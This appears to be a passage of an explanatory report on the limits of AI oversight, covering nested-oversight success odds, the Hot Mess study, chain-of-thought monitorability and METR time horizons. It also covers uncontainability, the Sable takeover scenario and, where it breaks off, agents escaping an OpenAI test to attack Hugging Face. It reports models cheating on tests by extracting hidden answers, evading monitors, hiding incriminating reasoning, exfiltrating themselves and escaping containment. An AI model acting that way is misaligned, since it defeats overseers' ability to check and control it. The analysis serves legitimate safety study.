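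Engels and colleagues expected skill at a game to stay flat, then rise, then level off as general ability increases. At the low end, a toddler who gets slightly cleverer still loses every game of chess. At the high end, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent they are. The researchers tested this on a game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total and the first to reach 21 wins. Skill followed the expected curve. A player who reaches 16 can always win on the next turn, and a model that has worked out the full strategy cannot improve further. This limit protects an overseer, because an opponent that has reached it gains nothing from further intelligence.

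They then fitted lines to the models' results in four games and estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability. At that gap, voters would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times in eleven. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a deduction game in which villagers try to identify a secret killer), 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The debate estimate is the highest, but a judge could succeed 50% of the time by tossing a coin. In the main debate test, models with more general ability were better judges but not better debaters, so better judges are still worth having.

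These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. The chain works only if every step does. To see what a chain can add, suppose that overseers and opponents both gain one point of skill at the game for every point of general ability, and that the final opponent is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability but equal to it in skill at the game.

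With a single step, the overseer and the final opponent are evenly matched, so oversight succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, the overseer first faces a model halfway up, which is 200 points weaker at the game than the final opponent. The overseer's 200-point advantage gives a 76% chance of success. If that step succeeds, the halfway model then oversees the final opponent, also with a 200-point advantage. The chance that both steps succeed is 0.76 × 0.76, or 58%.

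| Steps in the chain | Overseer's advantage at each step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 300 points | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 360 points | 89% | 31% |

Shortening the steps makes each one safer, but only up to a limit. Even against a model no more able than itself, an overseer in this example would have a 400-point advantage and about a 91% chance of success. Beyond two steps, the added chances of failure outweigh the added safety of each step. In games that favour the opponent when both players have the same general ability, the best chain seems to be a single step.

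The risk also accumulates with repeated use. If oversight of each new generation of AI had a 10% chance of failing permanently, people would more likely than not have lost control after seven generations. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but Engels and colleagues caution that they might not be, since one bad step could affect later ones. Their experiments used only models from 2025 or earlier, no person acted as an overseer, and the opponents acted as adversaries only because the researchers told them to. Newer judges would probably do better against those opponents, but newer opponents may have improved as well.

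### Suddenly or by degrees

In this model, oversight gets worse gradually. The overseer has a 50% chance of success against an equally skilled opponent. That falls to 24% when the opponent is 200 Elo points ahead at the game, 9% at 400 points and 3% at 600. The Elo formula produces a smooth decline whatever the data, so the better evidence is that skill in the four games changed fairly steadily with general ability, without a sudden jump, across the models Engels and colleagues tested.

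Other results do suggest thresholds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports a 2019 suggestion that debate helps only judges with some minimum ability. Elasky and colleagues' pairings also split into clear successes and failures. But changing the method can move the threshold. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest AI judges did 6.3% better when two advisers worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, while stronger judges did about 3% worse.

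As systems become more capable, judges will most likely get gradually worse on average, with complete failures on particular questions along the way. A judge can fail to see through an obfuscated argument even when both debaters know it is wrong, and may accept false claims without feeling any less sure. This gives step 2 some support, but it doesn't make superintelligence a threshold, because people already misjudge advice from much less capable systems. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) also treats the move from a bounded gap to a radical one as a matter of degree, but argues that several forms of governance depend on the same ability to evaluate a system independently, so they would tend to fail together once people lost it.

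A gradual decline would give some warning if people kept testing judges on questions with known answers, as the debate experiments did. But they couldn't test judges this way on a plan whose results take twenty years to appear, and a judge who could no longer evaluate such a plan might feel as confident as before.

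## Reasoning models: whether longer thinking makes behaviour harder to foresee

Oversight is easier when people know roughly what a system is likely to do, because they can then test for it. Ilya Sutskever told NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, in December 2024 that with a system that reasons, "the more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes", according to Reuters' *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*. The first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, had come out a few months earlier. These are language models that write a chain of thought, meaning text for their own use, before they answer.

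A transcript of the talk, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, gives his grounds. In 2014 he and his colleagues had argued that a neural network with ten layers could do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. Most of the AI that followed copied this sort of quick intuition. He called such systems very predictable, presumably because people have the same intuitions and can guess the result. Reasoning goes beyond intuition, and he pointed out that the best chess programs are unpredictable even to the best human players. (Reuters adds AlphaGo's move 37 as an example.)

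In the same talk, however, Sutskever described the language models of the day as "strangely unreliable" and prone to confusion, which suggests that they were unpredictable too. He expected future systems to be incredibly unpredictable yet not get confused. These remarks are consistent only if a system can be unpredictable in more than one way.

### Surprising answers and varying answers

Suppose someone asks an AI ten times for the cheapest way to ship a piano from Oslo to Lima. The AI might give the same route every time, one that no shipping agent had considered, or it might give ten different routes, some of which would fail to get the piano to Lima. The person asking could not have predicted the answer in either case.

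The customer could still have expected a low price with the clever route. This is Vingean uncertainty, the kind Sutskever's chess example illustrates. When there are ten different routes, the customer cannot be confident about the price either. Language models usually choose each token at random from a list of likely ones, so the same question can lead to different answers, and a long chain of thought gives the answers more chances to diverge.

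When an AI's answers vary, people can ask the same question many times and count how often things go wrong. This doesn't help with surprising answers, because the AI would only repeat the same surprise, and somebody would have to work out whether its approach was any good. Variation is not always a fault, though, as when a good poker player deliberately bluffs at random.

### The Hot Mess study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much the mistakes of AI models vary. They wanted to know whether very capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They generally put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

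error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how much individual results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when a model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

For programming tasks, the model's code scored 1 for each automatic test it passed and 0 for each it failed. Two models could each fail one test in four and still differ in error-incoherence. If the first always fails the same test, all its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. If the second fails a random test each time, its average score on every test is 0.75, which is 0.25 short of 1, so its squared bias is 0.0625. Its variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. These add up to 0.25, the same error as the first model's, but three quarters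 of it is variance.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed software, and answered safety questions, such as how they would react to being disconnected. In every setting, errors became more random as the models thought longer or took more actions.

Hard questions tend to get long answers, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were clearly more random. Even this does not settle the matter, because a short argument can plausibly support only a few of the possible answers, while a long one might support nearly any of them, whether a person or a model is reasoning.

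The researchers also gave models a larger thinking budget. Accuracy rose, and errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. So more thinking does not in itself make a model's answers less consistent. An unusually long chain of thought may be a sign that the model is stuck.

Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, they improved faster at heading for the right point than at keeping to the path towards it.

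### Accidents or hidden plans

These results bear on the hidden premise that a dangerous system's aims differ from people's. A secret plan requires many steps toward the same goal, and random errors interrupt it. Hägele and colleagues therefore think future failures may look more like industrial accidents than secret plans. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about goals that people train into a system by mistake, like the one in Wiener's bottle factory, because greater ability won't remove such bias.

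A forum post, RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, raises several objections to the study. (Most of the study's researchers had ties to Anthropic.) The most important is that error-incoherence is a proportion of the model's error, so it doesn't show how large that error is. A model that fails each test at random once in 100 runs scores 0.99, close to the maximum, but most people would call it dependable. If it also had a harmful goal, its rare failures would not protect anyone. The study's team replied that it had caused confusion by using "coherence" in a sense narrower than its usual meaning, and agreed that some of its writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

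RobertM also argues that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. In a later summary, the team describes the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent, which seems fair. The finding about the length of reasoning is more robust.

Another objection is that the study in effect assumes that systems do not hide their aims. In principle, if a system consistently worked towards a secret goal, its errors would show up as bias. But if it behaved well whenever people tested it, there would be no errors to split into bias and variance.

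Random errors also protect people only as long as they stop the system from doing useful work. Suppose a job has 500 steps, all of which must go right. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job in about 0.7% of attempts. At 99.9%, it finishes in about 61%. AI companies want systems that can complete long useful jobs, and the reliability this requires would also be enough for long harmful ones.

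The study is about mistakes, so it does not directly test Sutskever's claim, which he illustrated with moves that turn out to be good. On step 1, it shows that people often cannot foresee which mistake a model will make on a particular run, although with enough runs they can estimate how often it makes mistakes.

### Reading the chain of thought

When a model writes out its reasoning, a person or another program can read about a planned action and may be able to stop it, even if nobody foresaw it long in advance. Gizmodo reports that in mid-2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and other researchers argued in a joint paper that this is a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. It works only if the text reflects the reasoning that leads to the action. A company can undermine it by penalising a model for incriminating thoughts, since the model may learn to leave them out and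 still act the same way.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, had access to the raw chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour, and did so fairly openly. METR found this openness reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR also gave OpenAI credit for not training against the chain of thought. But it would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

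OpenAI released the next model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's monitorability, meaning how well others can tell from its reasoning what it is doing, had decreased. The Stack quotes the model's official documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" from previous models. Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

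Astra did better in other respects. It received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks. The straightforward explanation, which OpenAI's other tests support, is that Astra misbehaves less. But a model could also get fewer flags because it had become harder to monitor, an ambiguity METR had warned about. OpenAI stresses that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It also concludes that people need ways to audit a model without relying on its chain of thought.

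A model can do part of its thinking without writing anything. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports tests in which Astra could not write out its reasoning. It estimates the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time, measured by how long a person would take. That length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had expected models to reach 30 minutes only at the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks they had. Still, if it is about right, someone who reads only the chain of thought could miss work that would take a person half an hour.

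A model's design also affects how easily people can monitor its reasoning. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation before it produces any text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that this did not necessarily make Astra's reasoning harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could not read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, urged Pachocki to lead efforts towards an industry standard.

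Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of reading what it writes, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. The model's choice of words cannot mislead them this way, but they have to establish what each pattern of activity means. A pattern that represented a plan to deceive users would be harder to confirm than a chess concept, because nobody has a verified record of a model's intentions to check it against.

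### Testing on long tasks

Another way to foresee what a system will do is to test it, but this takes longer when the tasks are long. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one run out of 1,000. Testers need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For quiz questions, that takes an afternoon. If each run lasts 12 hours, it takes 36,000 hours of machine time, and somebody has to examine the records.

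METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, shows how the difficulty has grown. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results to find the task length, measured by how long a person needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. The model itself may be much faster. By mid-2026 the set had almost too few long tasks to measure the best models. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, so a single success or failure among those five could shift the result considerably.

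Sol's cheating made matters worse. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and its estimate depends almost entirely on how it counts these attempts:

| How METR counts cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
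|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 11,400 hours is nearly six years. METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, but based this judgment on the general trend and other test results OpenAI supplied.

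The cheating also shows how a prediction can mislead. Someone who expected Sol to score well would have been right in a sense, but wrong to infer that it could do the work. As with Deep Blue, a useful forecast depends on knowing the system's goal.

Even without cheating, the estimates depend on the tasks. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to five hours, so a steady rate of doubling need not mean steady progress.

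METR released new measurements in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that were much longer or more open-ended. One task was to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these need human markers, so they take longer to score than code that a program can check.

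Time horizons may also exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks models can manage in real research are much shorter than the charts suggest, and that the gap is widening. He thinks the tests favour tidy problems with a clear pass or fail. If he is right, people are overestimating present systems, which is less dangerous than underestimating them but still a failure of foresight.

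### Extending the trends to superintelligence

Current models are evidence for step 1 as it applies to particular actions, because people can't reliably predict which error a model will make on its next run or which shortcut it will find in a test. But none of these models is a superintelligence, and most of the difficulty comes from random variation, unclear goals and poor tests, which can affect much weaker systems too. It would be a mistake to assume that the difficulty simply grows with scale.

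Hägele and colleagues note that a language model's average error in predicting text generally falls along a smooth curve as the model gets larger. Their own results, however, show no single trend to extrapolate. As models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent on the hardest. Questions that are hard for a 2025 model would presumably be easy for a superintelligence, so its errors on those might be rare and consistent, while its errors on harder problems could be of any kind.

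The method also requires researchers to know the right answer to every question. On problems that no person can solve, they could still measure how much a superintelligence's answers varied, but they could not tell whether the answers it kept giving were right or wrong.

How readable a model's reasoning is depends partly on how companies design it. A company could keep more of a very capable system's thinking in text, which might slow it down, or give a less capable system a design that hides nearly all of its thinking. Astra is more capable than Sol and less monitorable, but it also has a new design and was trained with new methods, so comparing the two cannot show how much of the drop in monitorability was due to ability alone.

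## The eleventh century and the air conditioner: plans that would not be recognised

Reading an AI system's plan is of little use to someone who cannot tell whether the plan would work. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of people in the eleventh century who want a cooler house. They would understand a proposal to bring in cold water from a nearby river, but they would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to cool the house unless somebody switched one on or explained how it worked.

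In an air conditioner, a compressor squeezes a gas, which makes it hot. The gas flows through a coil outside the house, where it gives up heat to the air and turns into a liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow opening into lower pressure, becomes cold, and takes heat from the room as it flows through a second coil. To understand from a drawing why this cools a room, a reader has to know how pressure affects temperature and that electricity can turn a motor. An eleventh-century reader who learned only that part of the machine gets hot might reasonably mistake it for a stove.

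*Strong uncontainability*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, sets the story a century earlier and draws a definition from it. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can think of plans that work through causes people cannot yet model, and has some way to carry them out. People who knew its exact plan would still not expect it to succeed until somebody told them further facts. This is the strongest version of step 2 of the scale argument, the claim that people cannot evaluate the plans they see. Deep Blue's chess moves do not meet the definition, because its opponents knew all the rules that made the moves work and lacked only the calculation.

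The definition concerns judgements made before a plan is carried out. Anyone standing beside a running air conditioner can feel that it works, so people who can easily try a plan out may not need to understand it. But a trial doesn't help with a plan that can happen only once, and it reveals only the effects that people think to look for. Manufacturers began filling cooling machines with chlorofluorocarbons around 1930. The engineers understood their machines well but missed the most harmful effect, and chemists didn't warn until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

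An agent can also be strongly uncontainable in one domain and not in another. An agent that can only fill in squares cannot invent a baffling way to win at noughts and crosses. Arbital adds that a program might have other options, such as using its transistors as a radio, getting onto the internet and offering a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

### Rich domains and the record of past centuries

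One reason to expect strong uncontainability is that most of the world is a rich domain, unlike noughts and crosses as a pure game. *rich domain*, another Alignment Forum entry, calls a domain rich if people cannot search it for all the best strategies and their knowledge of its workings does not let them easily rule events out. It ranks noughts and crosses played against a real person as richer than chess and Go as pure games, and the human brain, the internet and the world as a whole as richer still. *real is rich* gives the example of a real chess match, in which a player can annoy or drug the opponent, bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras to make it look as if the opponent cheated.

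This list shows how much people leave out when they think only of legal moves, but an eleventh-century chess player would have understood bribes and poison. Richness explains why people would fail to foresee a plan. They would also fail to recognise it only if it used something they didn't know about.

*Strong uncontainability* suggests human psychology as a rich and partly unknown domain, since past ways of exploiting it have often been surprising. That may be right, but the experiments on AI persuasion do not yet show it. The AI in those experiments beat the best human persuaders mainly by making more claims more quickly, which is a familiar method.

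The other reason is that the people of the tenth century could not have contained those of the twentieth, and there is no obvious reason to think people today are the first to know the true laws of nature. This is a strong argument that important facts remain unknown, but a weaker one about any particular plan, because people understand some subjects far better than others. The same entry gives the example of chemistry. People have observed its rules precisely and can explain them by the behaviour of molecules, so they can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals.

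Lead cannot be turned into gold chemically, but physicists have turned minute amounts of it into gold in particle accelerators. A guard who knew the chemistry and concluded that nobody could ever make gold from lead would have been wrong.

The Fermi paradox provides weaker evidence of the same kind. The universe seems big and old enough for other civilisations to have arisen, yet people have seen no sign of them. If undiscovered physics made it possible to reach new places faster than light, the absence of visitors would be even harder to explain. So even the most powerful agents probably face limits, but those limits may be too high to reassure anyone on Earth.

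### From an unknown plan to a forecast of harm

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply this reasoning to superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Kraus's (2025) review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they compare people fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The machine could think thousands of times faster than a person and copy itself within minutes. It could also use strategies nobody can anticipate, from fields of science that people don't yet understand.

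According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, the chapter on this conflict also discusses the objection that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics. That objection is not enough, because an air conditioner breaks no law of physics and a medieval reader would still have failed to recognise it.

An unrecognisable plan may be harmless or even welcome, as the air conditioner was. To forecast harm, Yudkowsky and Soares also need a claim about what an AI would aim for. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training rather than design them, and that training for success produces a system that behaves as if it wants things. Its aims may be only loosely related to what its makers intended. For example, evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, and produced people who crave ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have strange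 purposes and to see little use in keeping people around.

But if nobody knows those purposes, how can anyone know they will be bad for people? The usual answer is instrumental convergence, the idea that nearly any goal is easier to reach if a system has more resources and continues to exist. Suppose a forecaster can think of 100 goals a system might have, considers them equally likely, and finds that 95 would be easier to reach with more electricity. The forecaster can then be 95% sure that more electricity would help the system, without knowing its goal. People need electricity too, and they can switch the system off, so many different goals would give it a reason to get people out of the way.

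This argument would make up for a weakness of Vingean uncertainty, which allows a confident forecast only to someone who knows the system's goals. The argument is clever, but it assumes that those goals are picked at random from a list, and companies don't pick them that way. Kraus points out that AI companies can pause training, test the results and make changes, which no engineer could do with evolution. If training usually produces systems that care about people or have only modest goals, it doesn't matter how many dangerous goals are possible.

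A system also won't necessarily take a resource by force just because the resource would help it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that any successful chess program protects its queen because this helps it win. But strong programs also sacrifice the queen when that wins, as AlphaZero did after its bishop's detour. A system might likewise leave people alone if it would lose more than it gained by fighting them, or accept being switched off if that served its goal.

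Instrumental convergence can predict a conflict over resources, but the prediction doesn't make the plan any easier to recognise and gives little guidance on what to guard. An eleventh-century observer told that people a thousand years later would fight over resources might have guessed land and grain, but not oil or uranium.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about how such a conflict might go. An AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, runs it where nobody is watching, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Later it becomes a superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. Anybody who saw the plan for the steps before superintelligence would recognise it as a disaster. Sable succeeds because people don't see the plan, which is a different problem from strong uncontainability and has more familiar remedies. Kraus suggests better security at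 companies and laboratories, and cheap AI models that continuously read a system's outputs and memory. He adds that billions of other capable AI agents might exist by then, some of them on people's side. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on people's side either.

Kraus also doubts that society would be as careless as the story requires. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis when the story opens, yet its makers do no real safety testing. Outside groups such as METR already test leading companies' models, though with the difficulties described earlier.

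Many researchers hope to use AI to find ways of giving later systems the right aims. Yudkowsky and Soares apply step 2 to this plan, arguing in the book's online material that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are right. If so, people would be especially bad at evaluating the advice they most needed. Kraus calls the claim rather bold, and it does seem too general. People can test some proposals' predictions on present systems, but nobody can safely test whether a method will still work on a system powerful enough to defeat everyone.

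### A gap in knowledge

The medieval householder in the thought experiment and the cavalryman of 1825 had the same kind of brain as a modern engineer. A child born in the eleventh century and brought up in the twenty-first could learn to repair air conditioners. The two centuries differed in knowledge, and teaching can close that gap. The definition of strong uncontainability allows for this, since it applies to people who have not yet learned the relevant facts.

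The pupils could also test some of the lessons themselves. A medieval smith could fit a tight piston into a cylinder, squeeze the air inside, and feel the metal get warm. A long explanation made of steps like this would be much easier to evaluate than the finished drawing.

*strong uncontainability* covers the separate question of whether a superintelligence would have powers that nobody could explain to people even after they had seen them, as when a chimpanzee comes across an air conditioner. Such powers would require a gap in quality of thought. The entry leaves the question open, and the medieval example is not evidence of such a gap. It shows what many ordinary minds can do in a thousand years, so it better illustrates superior speed or numbers.

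A gap in knowledge can still be too wide to close in time. Learning is much faster than discovery. A physics student can learn in about four years a good part of what researchers took four centuries to work out. But if a superintelligence made that much progress every year, each year would add four years of lessons, and after a decade a student would need 40 years to catch up. People could divide the subjects among themselves, though anyone judging a plan that drew on all of them would have to rely on specialists who each understood a part.

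Another problem is that the teacher would be the system whose plan is being judged. It could teach only true and testable lessons and still leave out the one that would have led its pupils to reject the plan.

### Deutsch's objection

David Deutsch, a physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, denies that any mind could have ideas that people cannot understand. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that a brain can run any program a computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that people could overcome both limits with technology. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, for instance, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

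The astronomer Martin Rees suggests that extraterrestrials might understand ideas that people can't, just as apes can't understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch also answers this suggestion. He argues that any special hardware this required would have to be a kind of computer, and that engineers could in principle build a device that sent the same signals and connect it to a human brain, which could then have those ideas too.

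Patel doubts that people can expand a brain's memory and speed so easily. He also observes that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people cannot do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and he questions whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch thinks nearly all of them could if they acquired the relevant education and culture. He compares them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin. Nothing about the man's brain prevents him from learning it, but he will never want it enough to do the learning.

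That example shows why the objection gives little comfort. The ability to learn Mandarin does not help someone who has to sign a contract in Mandarin this afternoon. A judge fails if the explanation takes too long or if nobody will make the effort to follow it. Deutsch allows that people are limited in speed and memory, and a system gains both as its scale increases. Until people can add speed and memory to their own brains, a system could remain beyond their understanding even if they were capable of grasping every idea involved.

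Carrying out a computation is also different from understanding it. A clerk with endless paper could work through a superintelligence's thoughts one instruction at a time and still not know whether the plan was good. *Strong uncontainability* treats this as a trivial exception to the claim that people might never understand. Deutsch means more by an explanation than a list of steps to carry out, but a brain's ability to run any program does not by itself show that people can understand every explanation.

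If Deutsch is right, people could eventually understand any plan. Evidence for or against this is hard to get, because an idea that nobody can understand looks the same as one that nobody has understood yet. The practical version of step 2 does not depend on whether Deutsch is right. A sixteenth-century general, for example, could probably learn how a nuclear bomb works, but that knowledge would not protect his army from one.

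### Whether people could follow superhuman thought

The argument from incomprehensibility depends heavily on whether people could understand a superhuman plan once they saw it. In chess they mostly can. A strong player who sees the whole of AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre can explain what it was for. But computers have also worked out perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left, and some of the forced wins take 50 moves or more. Nobody can give a short reason why those moves work; we know they do because the computer checked all the alternatives.

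But exhaustive checking is possible only in small domains. A superintelligence could not test every possible drug, so it would need general ideas about which ones to try, and people may be able to learn them. It would be more worrying if the superintelligence had excellent judgement that it could not put into words. People could test that judgement where results come quickly, but a treatment for ageing might take decades to show its side effects, and patients would have to decide long before then whether to trust it.

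Whether people need to understand a plan also depends on its purpose. A city planner whose streets baffled residents would have done the job badly, but a fraud can succeed without its victims understanding it.

Genewein and colleagues discuss the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis proposed by their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Systems trained mainly on human writing may, on this hypothesis, be confined to the concepts people already have, which would keep AI closer to human ways of thinking. Genewein and colleagues consider a modern AI model trained on just as much data, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

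If the barrier is real, a system trained this way might be superhuman only in speed and memory. Its plans could be enormous, but they would be easier to evaluate because they would consist of ideas that some person already understood. A single system might then never get much beyond human-level AI, although Genewein and colleagues think large groups of such systems still could.

The hypothesis rests largely on a thought experiment, though chess provides a partial real example. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, and Schut and colleagues found ideas in it that human players lacked. It could learn this way because the rules of the game let it practise against itself and find out at once what worked. Genewein and colleagues argue that to form new concepts about nature, a system would have to work from raw observations and test its ideas in the physical world, where chemical reactions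 and biological processes take time. So the systems most likely to have ideas foreign to people might also have to wait for experiments.

Advanced AI systems might form concepts that are hard for people to share. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by N. Lawrence that people think in broad abstractions because they communicate slowly and so must compress what they know. Machines that exchange data much faster may not need such coarse concepts, and might form very different ones or none at all. Training on human writing may push them towards human concepts, at least to some degree, and it is unclear which influence would be stronger.

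### What people can still predict

Even on the most pessimistic view, people would not be completely ignorant about a superintelligence. Finney (1998), in *Singularity*, a message to an internet discussion group, compared people with ants, which can predict some of what humans do. This is true, but such predictions are limited. Ants may learn to find crumbs where people picnic, but nothing in their experience would warn them that somebody plans to pave the field.

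In a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom proposed listing the values that influential people will plausibly hold when they build the first superintelligence, and working out what the world would look like if a system fully pursued each one. He thought the future would probably end up close to one of a fairly small number of outcomes. This method works only if builders succeed in giving the system the values they intend, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they would. Michael Nielsen suggests excluding whatever the laws of physics forbid, which has the advantage of applying whatever the system's values are.

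Genewein and colleagues have made a list of such limits:

| Limit | How it restricts a superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light. Erasing information costs energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only so much information. |
| Real time | Where a simulation is not accurate enough, as with organisms or economies, an experiment takes as long as it takes. |
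| Handling matter | Some arrangements of matter are impossible with finite space and energy, and building the others takes time and materials. |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements limit what any system can predict or control. |
| Complexity | Some problems need more computation than any computer could ever do. |
| Logic | No method solves the halting problem, and some mathematical statements have no proof in a given system. |

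They warn that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could perform a particular feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. In chess, for example, provably perfect play from the opening would require a search too large even for very advanced computers, so a superintelligence will not manage it. But a program can beat its opponents decisively without playing perfectly.

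A proof that some task is hard even to do fairly well would set a more useful limit. Few such proofs exist, and Genewein and colleagues explain why they may be hard to get. For many problems, we may only be able to learn how good an approximate solution can be, and how much computation it needs, by finding one and running it. They therefore expect forecasts of AI ability to rely mainly on measuring systems and extending the trends, a method that has sometimes worked remarkably well and sometimes failed.

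The limits on time and matter are probably the most important for safety, because they could give people a chance to notice a plan before it is complete. An engineer who took the drawing of an air conditioner back to the eleventh century would still have to make copper tubing, a motor and a supply of electricity, and the neighbours would see the workshop. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to shorten this stage by relying on simulations, getting more out of existing data and using its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that these methods could greatly speed up research, but thinks inventing something like the self-replicating factories might still be far from easy.

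People can also set their own limits by restricting what a system can reach. Players who beat Leela did something similar by trading pieces until few moves were left. *Strong uncontainability* considers an AI that runs in a sealed computer and communicates through very narrow channels, so it has little opportunity to exploit human psychology. The remaining risk is that it might use a physical effect nobody knows about. The entry asks, without answering, how confident people could reasonably be, under the best conditions, that they had contained such a system, and whether the figure would be closer to 20% or 80%.

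## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: many agents, none of them a superintelligence

An AI system may be able to get past the people in charge of it with a plan they could recognise. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. None of the agents was a superintelligence, and investigators could follow most of what they did once they had the records. The incident is a good test of whether the danger in the scale argument requires superhuman ability.

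### From a message board to an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many had an impossible task, because in an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs the specified flaw doesn't allow a break-in.

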